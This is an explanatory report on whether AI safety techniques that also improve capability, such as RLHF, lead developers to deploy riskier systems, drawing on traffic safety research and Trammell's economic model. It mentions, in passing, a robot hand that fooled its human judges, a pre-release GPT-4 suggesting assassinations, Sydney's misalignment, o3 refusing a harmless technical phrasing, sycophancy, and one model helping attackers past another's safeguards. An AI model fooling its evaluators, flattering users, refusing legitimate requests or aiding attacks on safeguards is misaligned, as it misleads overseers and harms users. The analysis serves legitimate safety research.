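# Risk compensation when AI safety techniques also boost capability

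## The claim and the terms it uses

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem so. For example, a driver whose car has better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. In a 2000 lecture surveying the subject for injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund said that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. Most of the research concerns road traffic, where the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit of new car-safety rules. Writers on AI policy have since applied the idea to companies that build AI systems.

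Risk compensation comes up in AI safety because many methods for making an AI system safer also make it a better product. Here, *dual-benefit technique* means any such method. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they rate highly. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that developers have used RLHF both to make models better at summarising text and to make them more likely to decline harmful requests. RLHF is a method of alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. A system that does what people intend is less likely to cause an accident, and people will also pay more for it.

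The worry is that a company adopts a technique like this because it helps sell the product, sees that its system now misbehaves less often, and responds by releasing something more capable or supervising the system less. Total risk then falls by less than the technique's inventors hoped, and might even rise.

### The four links

Laid out as a chain, the claim has four links:

1. A technique makes an AI system both safer and better at its job.
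2. Companies adopt the technique for the sake of the performance.
3. Having adopted it, they come to see the system as safer.
4. Because they see it as safer, they deploy it in riskier ways.

Deploying a model here means putting it to use, inside or outside the company. Deployment includes how widely the company uses the model, for what tasks, and with how much autonomy. A company that starts letting last year's model run code without a person's approval has changed its deployment, even if it has released nothing new.

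Each link can hold or fail separately. The first failed, for a while, inside OpenAI. According to Guest and colleagues, the company gave its GPT-4 model one round of RLHF to make it helpful and a later round to make it harmless. A tester who tried the version in between found that it did its best to satisfy any request, however vile. It suggested assassinating named leaders of the AI field to a tester who was playing an anti-AI radical. So RLHF had delivered the performance while leaving the risk of misuse as high as ever, or higher. (Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version.)

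Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, looks like a failure of the second link, because Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned but did not. The second link can also fail while the others hold. A company might adopt a technique purely out of caution, or because a law requires it, and still become less careful afterwards.

The third link concerns belief in a safety gain, which can be mistaken. Guest and colleagues cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which fooled the judges into thinking it was grasping the object. If a company makes a similar mistake about safety, there is no safety gain to offset any extra risk it takes, so that risk adds to the existing risk.

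As for the fourth, a company may correctly believe that its system is safer and still change nothing, perhaps because it was already deploying the system as widely as was profitable or because a regulator had set a limit. In that case, none of the safety gain is lost.

Strictly, risk compensation covers only the extra risk that people take because of a safety gain, or because they believe there was one. Suppose a coding assistant becomes twice as useful and no safer. Customers will use it more and the total risk will rise, but this is not risk compensation, because they are responding to usefulness rather than safety. Unlike a seat belt, a dual-benefit technique increases both safety and usefulness, so an outsider who sees wider deployment afterwards cannot easily tell which of them caused it.

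Guest and colleagues call the last two links a "dangerous valley" and identify them as a case of risk compensation. They argue that this can happen even if nobody is mistaken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn its developer 10 and benefit society by 20, while in a catastrophe the developer would lose 100 and society 1,000. The developer gains from a release whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only below 2%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, at a risk still too high for society to gain. Further work that cut the chance below 2% would end the valley, because society would then gain from the release too. Guest and colleagues think governments can manage the problem, for instance by licensing risky deployments, and they still want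 public money to go to alignment research.

### Measuring how much of the gain is lost

The offset rate is the share of an expected risk reduction that changed behaviour takes away:

offset rate = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ reduction expected with behaviour unchanged)

If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20% and deaths fall by 15%, the offset rate is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. A rate of 100% is a full offset, which leaves the risk unchanged, and a rate above 100% means the measure has backfired and raised the risk. The rate can be negative if a safety device makes people more careful.

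The same arithmetic appears in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of a traffic safety textbook (Evans, 1991). Evans writes the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the expected change, where *f* stands for the users' response, so the offset rate is −*f*. One experiment in the chapter gives a small-scale example. Evans and a colleague, Robert Herman, put drivers in a stationary car at a crossing on private roads and asked them for the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the stationary car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the gain.

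Evans's example of a backfire is painted pedestrian crossings. A study published in 1972 followed 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings for five years, and vehicles hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans attributes this to the paint giving pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful. The study counted collisions, so this explanation is a guess about what the pedestrians were thinking, but it fits the part of the definition about measures that only make an activity *seem* safer.

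Risk compensation can offset only part of a safety gain, whereas backfire more than cancels it, though people often confuse the two. Vrolix (2006), in the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, stresses that a driver who trades some of a safety gain for speed will probably still end up safer than before. Risk homeostasis is the theory that the offset is always full in the long run because people hold their risk at a fixed target level, and many researchers reject it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, which is a pattern in what people do, from homeostasis, which is a proposed psychological mechanism behind that pattern. Evidence of risk compensation is therefore not enough to establish homeostasis.

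The weak point of the offset rate is its denominator, which is an estimate of what the device would have achieved had behaviour stayed the same. That estimate may be too high. If the device in the example could only ever cut deaths by 15%, the true offset rate is zero, and the apparent 25% comes from an engineer's overestimate. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" for a related reason, which is that it names an observation after one explanation of it. He preferred "human behavior feedback". The older term has stuck, but his objection is a good reason to ask for evidence that behaviour changed, and not only that results fell short of the estimate.

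### Neighbouring claims

Several other arguments also conclude that safety work can disappoint or do harm, and writers on AI sometimes run them together with this one.

A separate argument is that safety research speeds up AI progress directly. Guest and colleagues note that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, and a more useful product brings in money for training the next model. Research into how neural networks work internally has also given other researchers ideas for designing better ones. Unlike risk compensation, this argument doesn't require anyone to feel safer or choose to accept more risk. The two arguments overlap when a developer deploys more freely after a safety gain, because the developer will also earn more and can spend the earnings on more capable models.

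Economists would call it crowding out when a charity or government pays for safety research that an AI company would have done anyway, and the company moves its own researchers to something else. The system ends up exactly as safe as it would have been without the funding. With risk compensation, the system does become safer, or at least seems to, and the company then does something riskier with it. A funder can avoid crowding out by picking work that companies neglect, but that doesn't stop a company from taking more risks once the work succeeds.

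A third argument is that weak safety measures may make the public and lawmakers feel that the problem is under control, and so reduce support for stronger ones. Guest and colleagues even suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not fix its chatbot Sydney. Sydney's behaviour alerted many people to alignment problems without causing much harm, and the available fix might not have worked on more capable systems. In this argument, the people who would have imposed stronger rules relax, while the company may not have changed its behaviour.

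In a related argument, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) argues that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and keeps growing more powerful until then, a safety measure that delays the failure makes it worse. The paper compares this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall, where a better grip only means a fall from higher up. The conclusion depends on failure being certain, which risk compensation does not assume. Risk compensation also leaves open the possibility that enough safety work would bring the risk close to zero.

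### Risk per use and total risk

Whether a safety gain has been lost can depend on what one counts. Air travel is the clearest case. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, reports that the chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. People also fly far more than they did. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* reports that the United Nations' aviation agency counted 387 deaths in 2025, or 78 per billion passengers, which implies about 5 billion passengers. At the old level of risk, that much flying would kill about 14,000 people a year. It is hard to believe the public would accept that, so safety must be part of why flying could grow, along with cheaper tickets and higher incomes.

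Total risk is the risk per use multiplied by the number of uses. When each boarding became 39 times safer, annual deaths would have stayed level only if boardings had also grown 39-fold. If boardings had grown tenfold, deaths would have fallen by about 74%. The safety gain alone would have cut them by 97%, so the offset rate would have been roughly 24%. This offset would not show up in the risk per boarding, which doesn't depend on the number of boardings.

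The same effect shows up over much shorter periods. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), reported 51 accidents in 2025, 16% above the five-year average of 44. The accident rate was 1.32 per million flights, only about 4% above its five-year average of 1.27, so most of the increase in accidents came from more flights.

For an AI system, one use might be a conversation or a task. If a technique halves the rate of harmful failures per task, doubling the number of tasks fully offsets the gain. If it cuts the rate by 90%, the number of tasks has to grow tenfold. This assumes that the new tasks are no more dangerous than the old ones, which is often wrong, because a failure by a system that controls a company's servers can do far more damage than a bad answer in a chat window. So a developer can truthfully report that its new model fails less often per task even as total harm rises. The benefits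 of the extra use may still outweigh the added harm, as they mostly do with flying.

### Why seat belts, brakes and hard hats

Researchers cannot randomly assign an alignment technique to half of the AI companies and compare them with the rest, so the nearest substitute is research on older safety devices. Those devices differ in ways that matter for the AI case. Vrolix's review collects researchers' lists of what makes compensation more likely. According to the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, people are more likely to change their behaviour if they gain something by it, and more likely to respond to a device that prevents accidents than to one that makes injuries less severe. Hedlund's list includes how tightly people's behaviour is controlled, since tight control leaves little room to compensate.

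A seat belt protects its wearer in a crash but doesn't change how the car drives. Antilock brakes help a driver stop and steer on a slippery road, and the driver can use that to drive faster. In both cases, the driver decides how to use the protection. A worker in a hard hat or harness often has less say, because an employer sets the task and the pace.

A dual-benefit technique is like antilock brakes because it improves performance as well as safety. An AI company is like a driver because it largely chooses its own speed, although an employee may be more like the worker in the harness. If Elvik and Hedlund are right, drivers should offset much more of the safety gain from antilock brakes than from seat belts by taking more risks, and workers should offset little of their safety gain wherever someone else controls the job.

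## Why companies adopt alignment methods that improve performance

The best-documented dual-benefit technique is RLHF, because OpenAI published figures for both its benefits and its drawbacks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, into InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT. The models are long obsolete, but people still cite these results when they argue about why companies adopt alignment methods.

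### How RLHF works

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in internet text, which made it awkward to use. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts, presumably because web pages with one writing exercise tend to contain several. InstructGPT wrote the story even though hardly any of its extra training was in French, so GPT-3 probably had most of the ability already and only needed training to do what people asked.

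OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to teach that habit. They first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate a set of answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Then came the ratings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices as well as possible, using the rule

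probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model became too different from the version trained by imitation. The reward model only roughly predicts what people like, so optimizing a language model too strongly for its scores produces bad answers that still score well.

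This procedure doesn't separate safety from usefulness. A contractor might rank an answer low because it ignored the question, invented a fact or insulted somebody, and the reward model combines all of these into one score. Training towards a higher score therefore tends to improve usefulness and safety together, as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

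Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3's. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

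The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A manager with no interest in safety could have approved the project for these reasons.

But RLHF made the model worse on several standard tests. The paper calls this an *alignment tax*, meaning the performance or money a developer gives up to align a system. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the model's original training, which was predicting ordinary text, into RLHF. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples included in the prompt.

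| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading comprehension with reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Even with the ordinary text mixed in, the score on DROP without worked examples in the prompt fell from 27.5 to 15.2. Few customers would have noticed, though, because they mostly wanted text written or ideas suggested. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption", and that companies would then have a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

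The evidence that InstructGPT was safer is weaker than the evidence that it was more useful. On a test of toxic language, InstructGPT and GPT-3 both averaged about 0.23 when the prompt included no instruction about tone. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 (0.20 against 0.23), but when told to be biased, it was more toxic (0.40 against 0.29). RLHF had made the model more obedient, which makes it safer only when the request is harmless. OpenAI had chosen to put helpfulness to the user first during training and to leave teaching the model to refuse for later.

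### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

OpenAI reported another gain a year later, in mathematics. Developers usually train reward models for maths problems on whether the final answer was right. This method, called outcome supervision, also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Under process supervision, people mark each step of the solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that every step was correct.

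"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared the two kinds of reward model by having each pick the best of 100 solutions written by the same language model. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time. The model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, only slightly better than taking the most common answer (61.3%). The two had learned from different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison less reliable, but training on steps also did better in a smaller experiment where the sets were identical.

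Lightman and colleagues called this a *negative alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performs better, and hoped it would encourage companies to adopt process supervision. However, they measured only performance. They argued that the method was safer because a model rewarded for steps that people endorse should have less opportunity to learn tricks that merely produce the right result. That's plausible, but they trained only the reward model, so they didn't test whether a language model trained this way behaved better. It is also unclear whether companies have adopted the method. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in 2024, it did not disclose in its public documentation whether it had used process supervision.

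### Reasoning about safety rules

OpenAI said it used deliberative alignment to train o1 and its successor o3 to handle dangerous requests. This method teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant rules, then records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developer then trains on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this method outperformed earlier safety training methods.

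o1 and o3 reasoned about whether to answer a request in full or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this could fail badly. They asked o3 two versions of a question about how to ignite a firework material from a distance. Both requested the same facts, but o3 answered the dry, technical version in full and refused the blunter one.

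OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5, scores each answer for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Take some invented scores. A complete answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, and so earn nothing. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might earn 0.1. An outline that leaves out the dangerous details could earn 0.6, so the model learns to write outlines. (The formula does leave some room for trading one against the other. A fully helpful answer that broke the rules slightly, with *s* = 0.7, would beat the outline.)

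To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and had people compare their answers to requests taken from ChatGPT. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusing model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but it was also more capable in general, so the training method doesn't explain the whole difference. Yuan and colleagues also found that the new models' remaining mistakes were milder. Among unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

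This is the clearest measured case of a technique that improved both safety and usefulness, and OpenAI adopted it in its main product. The company tested its own method, mostly with its own models as graders, but human reviewers who did not see the company's rules broadly agreed with the graders. Gains like these may also be less robust than they appear. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) notes several studies suggesting that safety alignment can be "surprisingly shallow", including one in which a weakly aligned model helped attackers get past a stronger model's safeguards.

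OpenAI also used the older refusal training, even though it reduced performance. Its policy when it launched GPT-4 in 2023 was to refuse anything too close to advice on wrongdoing, and it was still training models to refuse when it released o3 in 2025. A large performance loss evidently doesn't always prevent adoption, but the loss may have been small for ordinary customers. In the controlled comparison, the new method was only slightly more helpful on innocent requests but much more helpful on malicious ones, and a company loses little business by being unhelpful to malicious users. OpenAI didn't compare refusal training with no safety training, so the full performance loss is unknown.

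### Safety scores that rise with capability

If companies adopt safety methods because they improve performance, some of those methods may be mainly performance improvements labeled as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika raised this problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which uses the term *capabilities externality* for a side effect of safety research that makes models more capable in general. They think capability has a mixed effect on safety, since a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it. So a researcher who improves a safety score by making the model smarter has not shown that the total risk went down.

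RLHF is one of their examples. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences in tasks like summarising or writing code can make it smarter. They suggest that researchers instead model more durable human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

They say anyone proposing a safety method should measure both how much it improves a stated safety goal and how it affects general capability, such as a model's accuracy at recognising images. The method makes a clear contribution if it improves the balance between the two, and a still clearer one if capability hardly changes. They show that this is possible with anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike any the model has encountered before. More accurate image models are usually better at this, but some methods improve it without making the model more accurate.

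They also consider the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and cause companies to deploy models earlier, which is close to the claim about risk compensation. In 2022 they answered that many companies had no credible safety effort to feel secure about, but that the field should watch for this problem in future. The first half of that answer applies less well now, since the leading companies have safety teams and publish their results.

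Two years later, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and others (2024) measured in *Safetywashing* how far existing safety tests overlapped with capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each benchmark in a range of safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that a benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

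| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
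| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on those by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. The paper's term for this is "safetywashing". The negative figures are more worrying because, in this group of models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

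It was hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate strongly with general capability. Two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1%. Ren and colleagues therefore want developers of new safety benchmarks to measure and report this correlation.

Their result concerns benchmarks more than techniques. MT-Bench scores can track capability across 26 models even if RLHF improves any one of them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be quite different today. More recent criticism focuses on what the benchmarks leave out. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) grades them on, for example, whether they test a user's ability to redirect the model while it works or to check its output. Both criticisms are reasons to doubt a company that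 infers from its benchmark scores that its product has become safer.

### Did RLHF speed up AI development?

Some people concerned about AI risk think RLHF did more harm than good because it turned language models into a product. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, responded in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies had other ways to fix obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, but that somebody else would have developed it by then anyway.

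He also doubted that delay would have helped much. He thought that if companies had held back from making models useful, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realized what the models could do. In a footnote added later, he offered a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

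Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments under Christiano's post. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and prompting Google and Microsoft to race. He responded to the claim that others would soon have done the same by saying that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF before ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

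Christiano answered that ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have realised this within months anyway, probably with GPT-4.

In the InstructGPT results, contractors preferred the RLHF model to the one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, a bigger difference than "nearly as well" suggests. However, slight and strong preferences count the same, so the figure doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost by stopping at imitation. Christiano seems right that someone would have released a popular chatbot before long. But Habryka's point requires only a modest acceleration, and neither man's estimate can really be checked.

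Their disagreement also affects how to explain why companies adopted RLHF. If Habryka is right, RLHF was worth billions of dollars to whoever used it, and performance is enough to explain its adoption. If Christiano is right, a company interested only in revenue could have made do with imitation for a while, and its decision to use RLHF needs another explanation.

Christiano also addressed the complaint that RLHF hides problems and gives people a false sense of security. He found it hard to believe that a company without RLHF would respond to bad behaviour in its models by looking for a deep solution. He expected it to use a cruder patch or adopt RLHF later.

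### Is a negative alignment tax good news?

Other alignment researchers think the field should look for methods that improve performance. Companies are going to build more capable systems whatever anyone says, the argument goes, so the safety methods that spread will be the ones that help them do it. The ideal would be a method that removed the danger and also made systems so much better that no competitor could afford to leave it out. This view has some support among researchers. In a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers who work on grants, a clear majority rejected the idea that work on alignment and work on capabilities exclude each other. They had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than those colleagues turned out to be. (This shows what the researchers think, and can't tell us how many such methods exist.)

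Companies' incentive to adopt alignment methods that improve performance is in tension with Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice. A method that doesn't change capability doesn't add to the mixed effects they worry about, but it also gives a company no commercial reason to use it.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the alignment tax against different alternatives. RLHF had a negative tax compared with plain GPT-3 on most of what customers wanted. RLHF that also rewards harmlessness probably has a positive tax compared with RLHF that rewards only helpfulness, since the resulting model sometimes refuses to do what users ask. If a company could have gained more performance by spending the same money elsewhere, the method has a positive tax compared with that alternative, even though it improved the product.

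Another objection is that even if most alignment methods improve performance enough to be worth adopting, the easiest powerful system to build might still be a dangerous one, and only one company would need to build it.

### How to tell why a company adopted a method

A company's use of RLHF is weak evidence of its motives, because it would use RLHF whether it cared only about sales or only about preventing accidents. Cases where those two aims call for different decisions are more informative.

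OpenAI wanted more than performance from RLHF on GPT-4, because a company that wanted only performance would not have paid for the second round, which was for harmlessness. OpenAI's use of refusal training also suggests that performance was not its only goal.

Neither case proves that OpenAI was worried about catastrophe, because a chatbot that plans assassinations would also hurt its business. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps leading AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win over consumers. A company might therefore adopt a safety method for its reputation, even if the method didn't improve performance and the company gave no thought to the risk.

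The people who invent a method may also have different reasons from the people who put it into products. Christiano says he worked on RLHF as a step towards more ambitious alignment methods, when most researchers thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. His team refined it until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. There is no record of what persuaded the managers who approved that step, though the comparison with the cost of a larger model probably helped.

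There would be stronger evidence of a performance motive if a company dropped a method once a larger model did just as well without it, or passed over an inexpensive method with a big safety benefit because it did nothing for the product. Adopting a supposed safety method without ever measuring its effect on safety would also suggest this motive. Internal records of the decision would be better evidence than any of these.

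A company that adopts an alignment method to improve performance has less reason to check whether the method also made the system safer, and may assume that it did.

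## How one developer decides what to do with a safety gain

A company that adopts a dual-benefit technique and knows it works can keep the extra safety, or use it up by building something more capable or releasing it more widely. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) worked out what a developer with no rivals would do if it wanted only the best expected outcome for itself. In his simplest case, more safety work usually makes a catastrophe more likely.

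### Trammell's model

The developer chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have already done. (The developer does none of its own, which keeps crowding out from confusing matters.) The system then either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or never does. The probability of survival is

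*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

If *C* is zero, survival is certain. If *C* is half of *S*, the probability of survival is 61%, and if the two are equal, it is 37%. The probability depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*, so a developer that doubles *C* after *S* doubles faces the same risk as before.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the developer, which is why every unit of *C* adds the same amount. The developer wants the highest value of

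expected payoff = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer gains as long as the first rate is higher, and should stop when they are equal. That happens when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the best choice is

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is smaller than *k*, even the first bit of capability is too dangerous and the developer chooses *C* = 0.

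With this choice, the probability of survival becomes e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). When *k* is zero, the probability is 37% regardless of how much safety work is done, so the offset is always full. When *k* is positive, which Trammell considers the typical case, the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe, and survival becomes less likely as *S* rises. Safety work reduces the risk only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without the system worse than a catastrophe.

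Here are the numbers for *k* = 1 when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| | *S* | *C* | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 39% | 1.21 |
| After, if *C* stayed the same | 4 | 1 | 22% | 1.56 |
| After, with the developer's best choice | 4 | 3 | 53% | 1.89 |

The safety work should have cut the risk by about 17 percentage points. Instead, the risk rose by about 13 points, which makes the offset rate about 178%.

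Doubling *S* halved the proportional danger of each further unit of capability, so the developer raised *C* until *C* + *k* had also doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* was still 1, *C* had to triple, from 1 to 3, which means capability grew faster than safety. As a less abstract example, Trammell points out that if planes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

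He also compares safety work to a price cut on capability. A developer that accepts a 39% risk can have one unit of capability at *S* = 2 and two units at *S* = 4. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more or fewer potatoes depending on how well carrots replace them. Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. A developer with a positive *k* treats capability as a partial replacement for survival, so it ends up with a lower chance of survival.

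The developer isn't being foolish, since its expected payoff goes up. Other people may be worse off, though. Suppose the rest of society benefits from the system as much as the developer does, but values life without it at 9 instead of 1. Society's expected payoff then falls from 6.1 to 5.7, whereas it would have risen to 7.8 if *C* had stayed at 1. (Society would have been happier still with no system at all, which is worth 9.)

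### The performance ceiling

So far we have assumed that the developer could always gain by making its system more capable. In practice there is a *performance ceiling*, the most capability or deployment a developer could profitably choose if safety were no concern. For example, running more copies of a chatbot than users need would only cost money.

Suppose the ceiling is 1. At *S* = 2 the developer chooses *C* = 1, as before. At *S* = 4 it would choose 3 if there were no ceiling, but it gains nothing by raising *C* above 1, so it stays at 1. The risk falls from 39% to 22% and the offset is zero. In general, the developer raises *C* in response to safety work until *S* reaches the ceiling plus *k*, and no safety gain beyond that point is offset.

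Trammell uses the ceiling to explain why some activities seem to show more risk compensation than others. An airline would gain little from flying recklessly, perhaps slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved on the safety video, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster has a much better chance of winning. Studies apparently find especially strong compensation in professional stock-car racing, where drivers hold back a lot because of the danger.

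His more striking example is heroin, which people use much less than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous, and which currently causes fewer deaths. He thinks that if somebody made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now.

A strict ceiling has the odd result that the developer's response stops abruptly at the ceiling. Trammell doubts this, because he would expect a small improvement in aircraft safety to make pilots at least a little more careless or people fly a little more. More realistically, the benefits of extra capability would fade gradually, so a developer close to the ceiling would use up a small part of a safety gain.

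### Were developers holding back?

Risk compensation can only happen if developers are holding back to begin with. A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI developers weren't. If they were already going as fast as they could, safety work could not speed them up, so it would simply reduce risk. The commenter thought this might remain true until a catastrophe or a success.

Trammell largely agreed about 2024. Systems then were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns kept developers only slightly below the ceiling. He expected this to change if companies became able to build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk, because a careful developer would then stay far below the ceiling and have a lot of room to respond to safety work. He added a note to the post saying it wasn't obvious to him whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI. Companies have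 since held some models back over safety, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2024.

The commenter added that, in a future where developers do hold back, the main danger might come from whichever developer is most optimistic about the risk. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, so it could restrain that developer even while it reassures others. Trammell's model cannot represent this effect, because *S* only makes the system safer.

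Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint on capabilities and progress on safety as two of several separate factors in developing AI safely. This division is sensible, but if Trammell is right, progress on safety can reduce restraint.

### When the technique also raises the ceiling

In Trammell's model, safety work doesn't change the performance ceiling. A technique that improves both safety and capability might raise it, because a more useful system is worth deploying more widely. The next step, which extends his model to that case, is this report's own.

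The developer again starts with *k* = 1, *S* = 2 and a ceiling of 1 on *C*. The technique doubles *S* to 4 and also raises the ceiling to 2. The developer would like to choose *C* = 3 but stops at the new ceiling. The ratio of *C* to *S* is again one half, so the risk returns to 39% and the increase in *C* fully offsets the safety gain. The size of the offset depends on the ceilings.

| Ceiling after the technique | *C* | Risk of catastrophe | Offset rate |
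|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 31% | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 100% |
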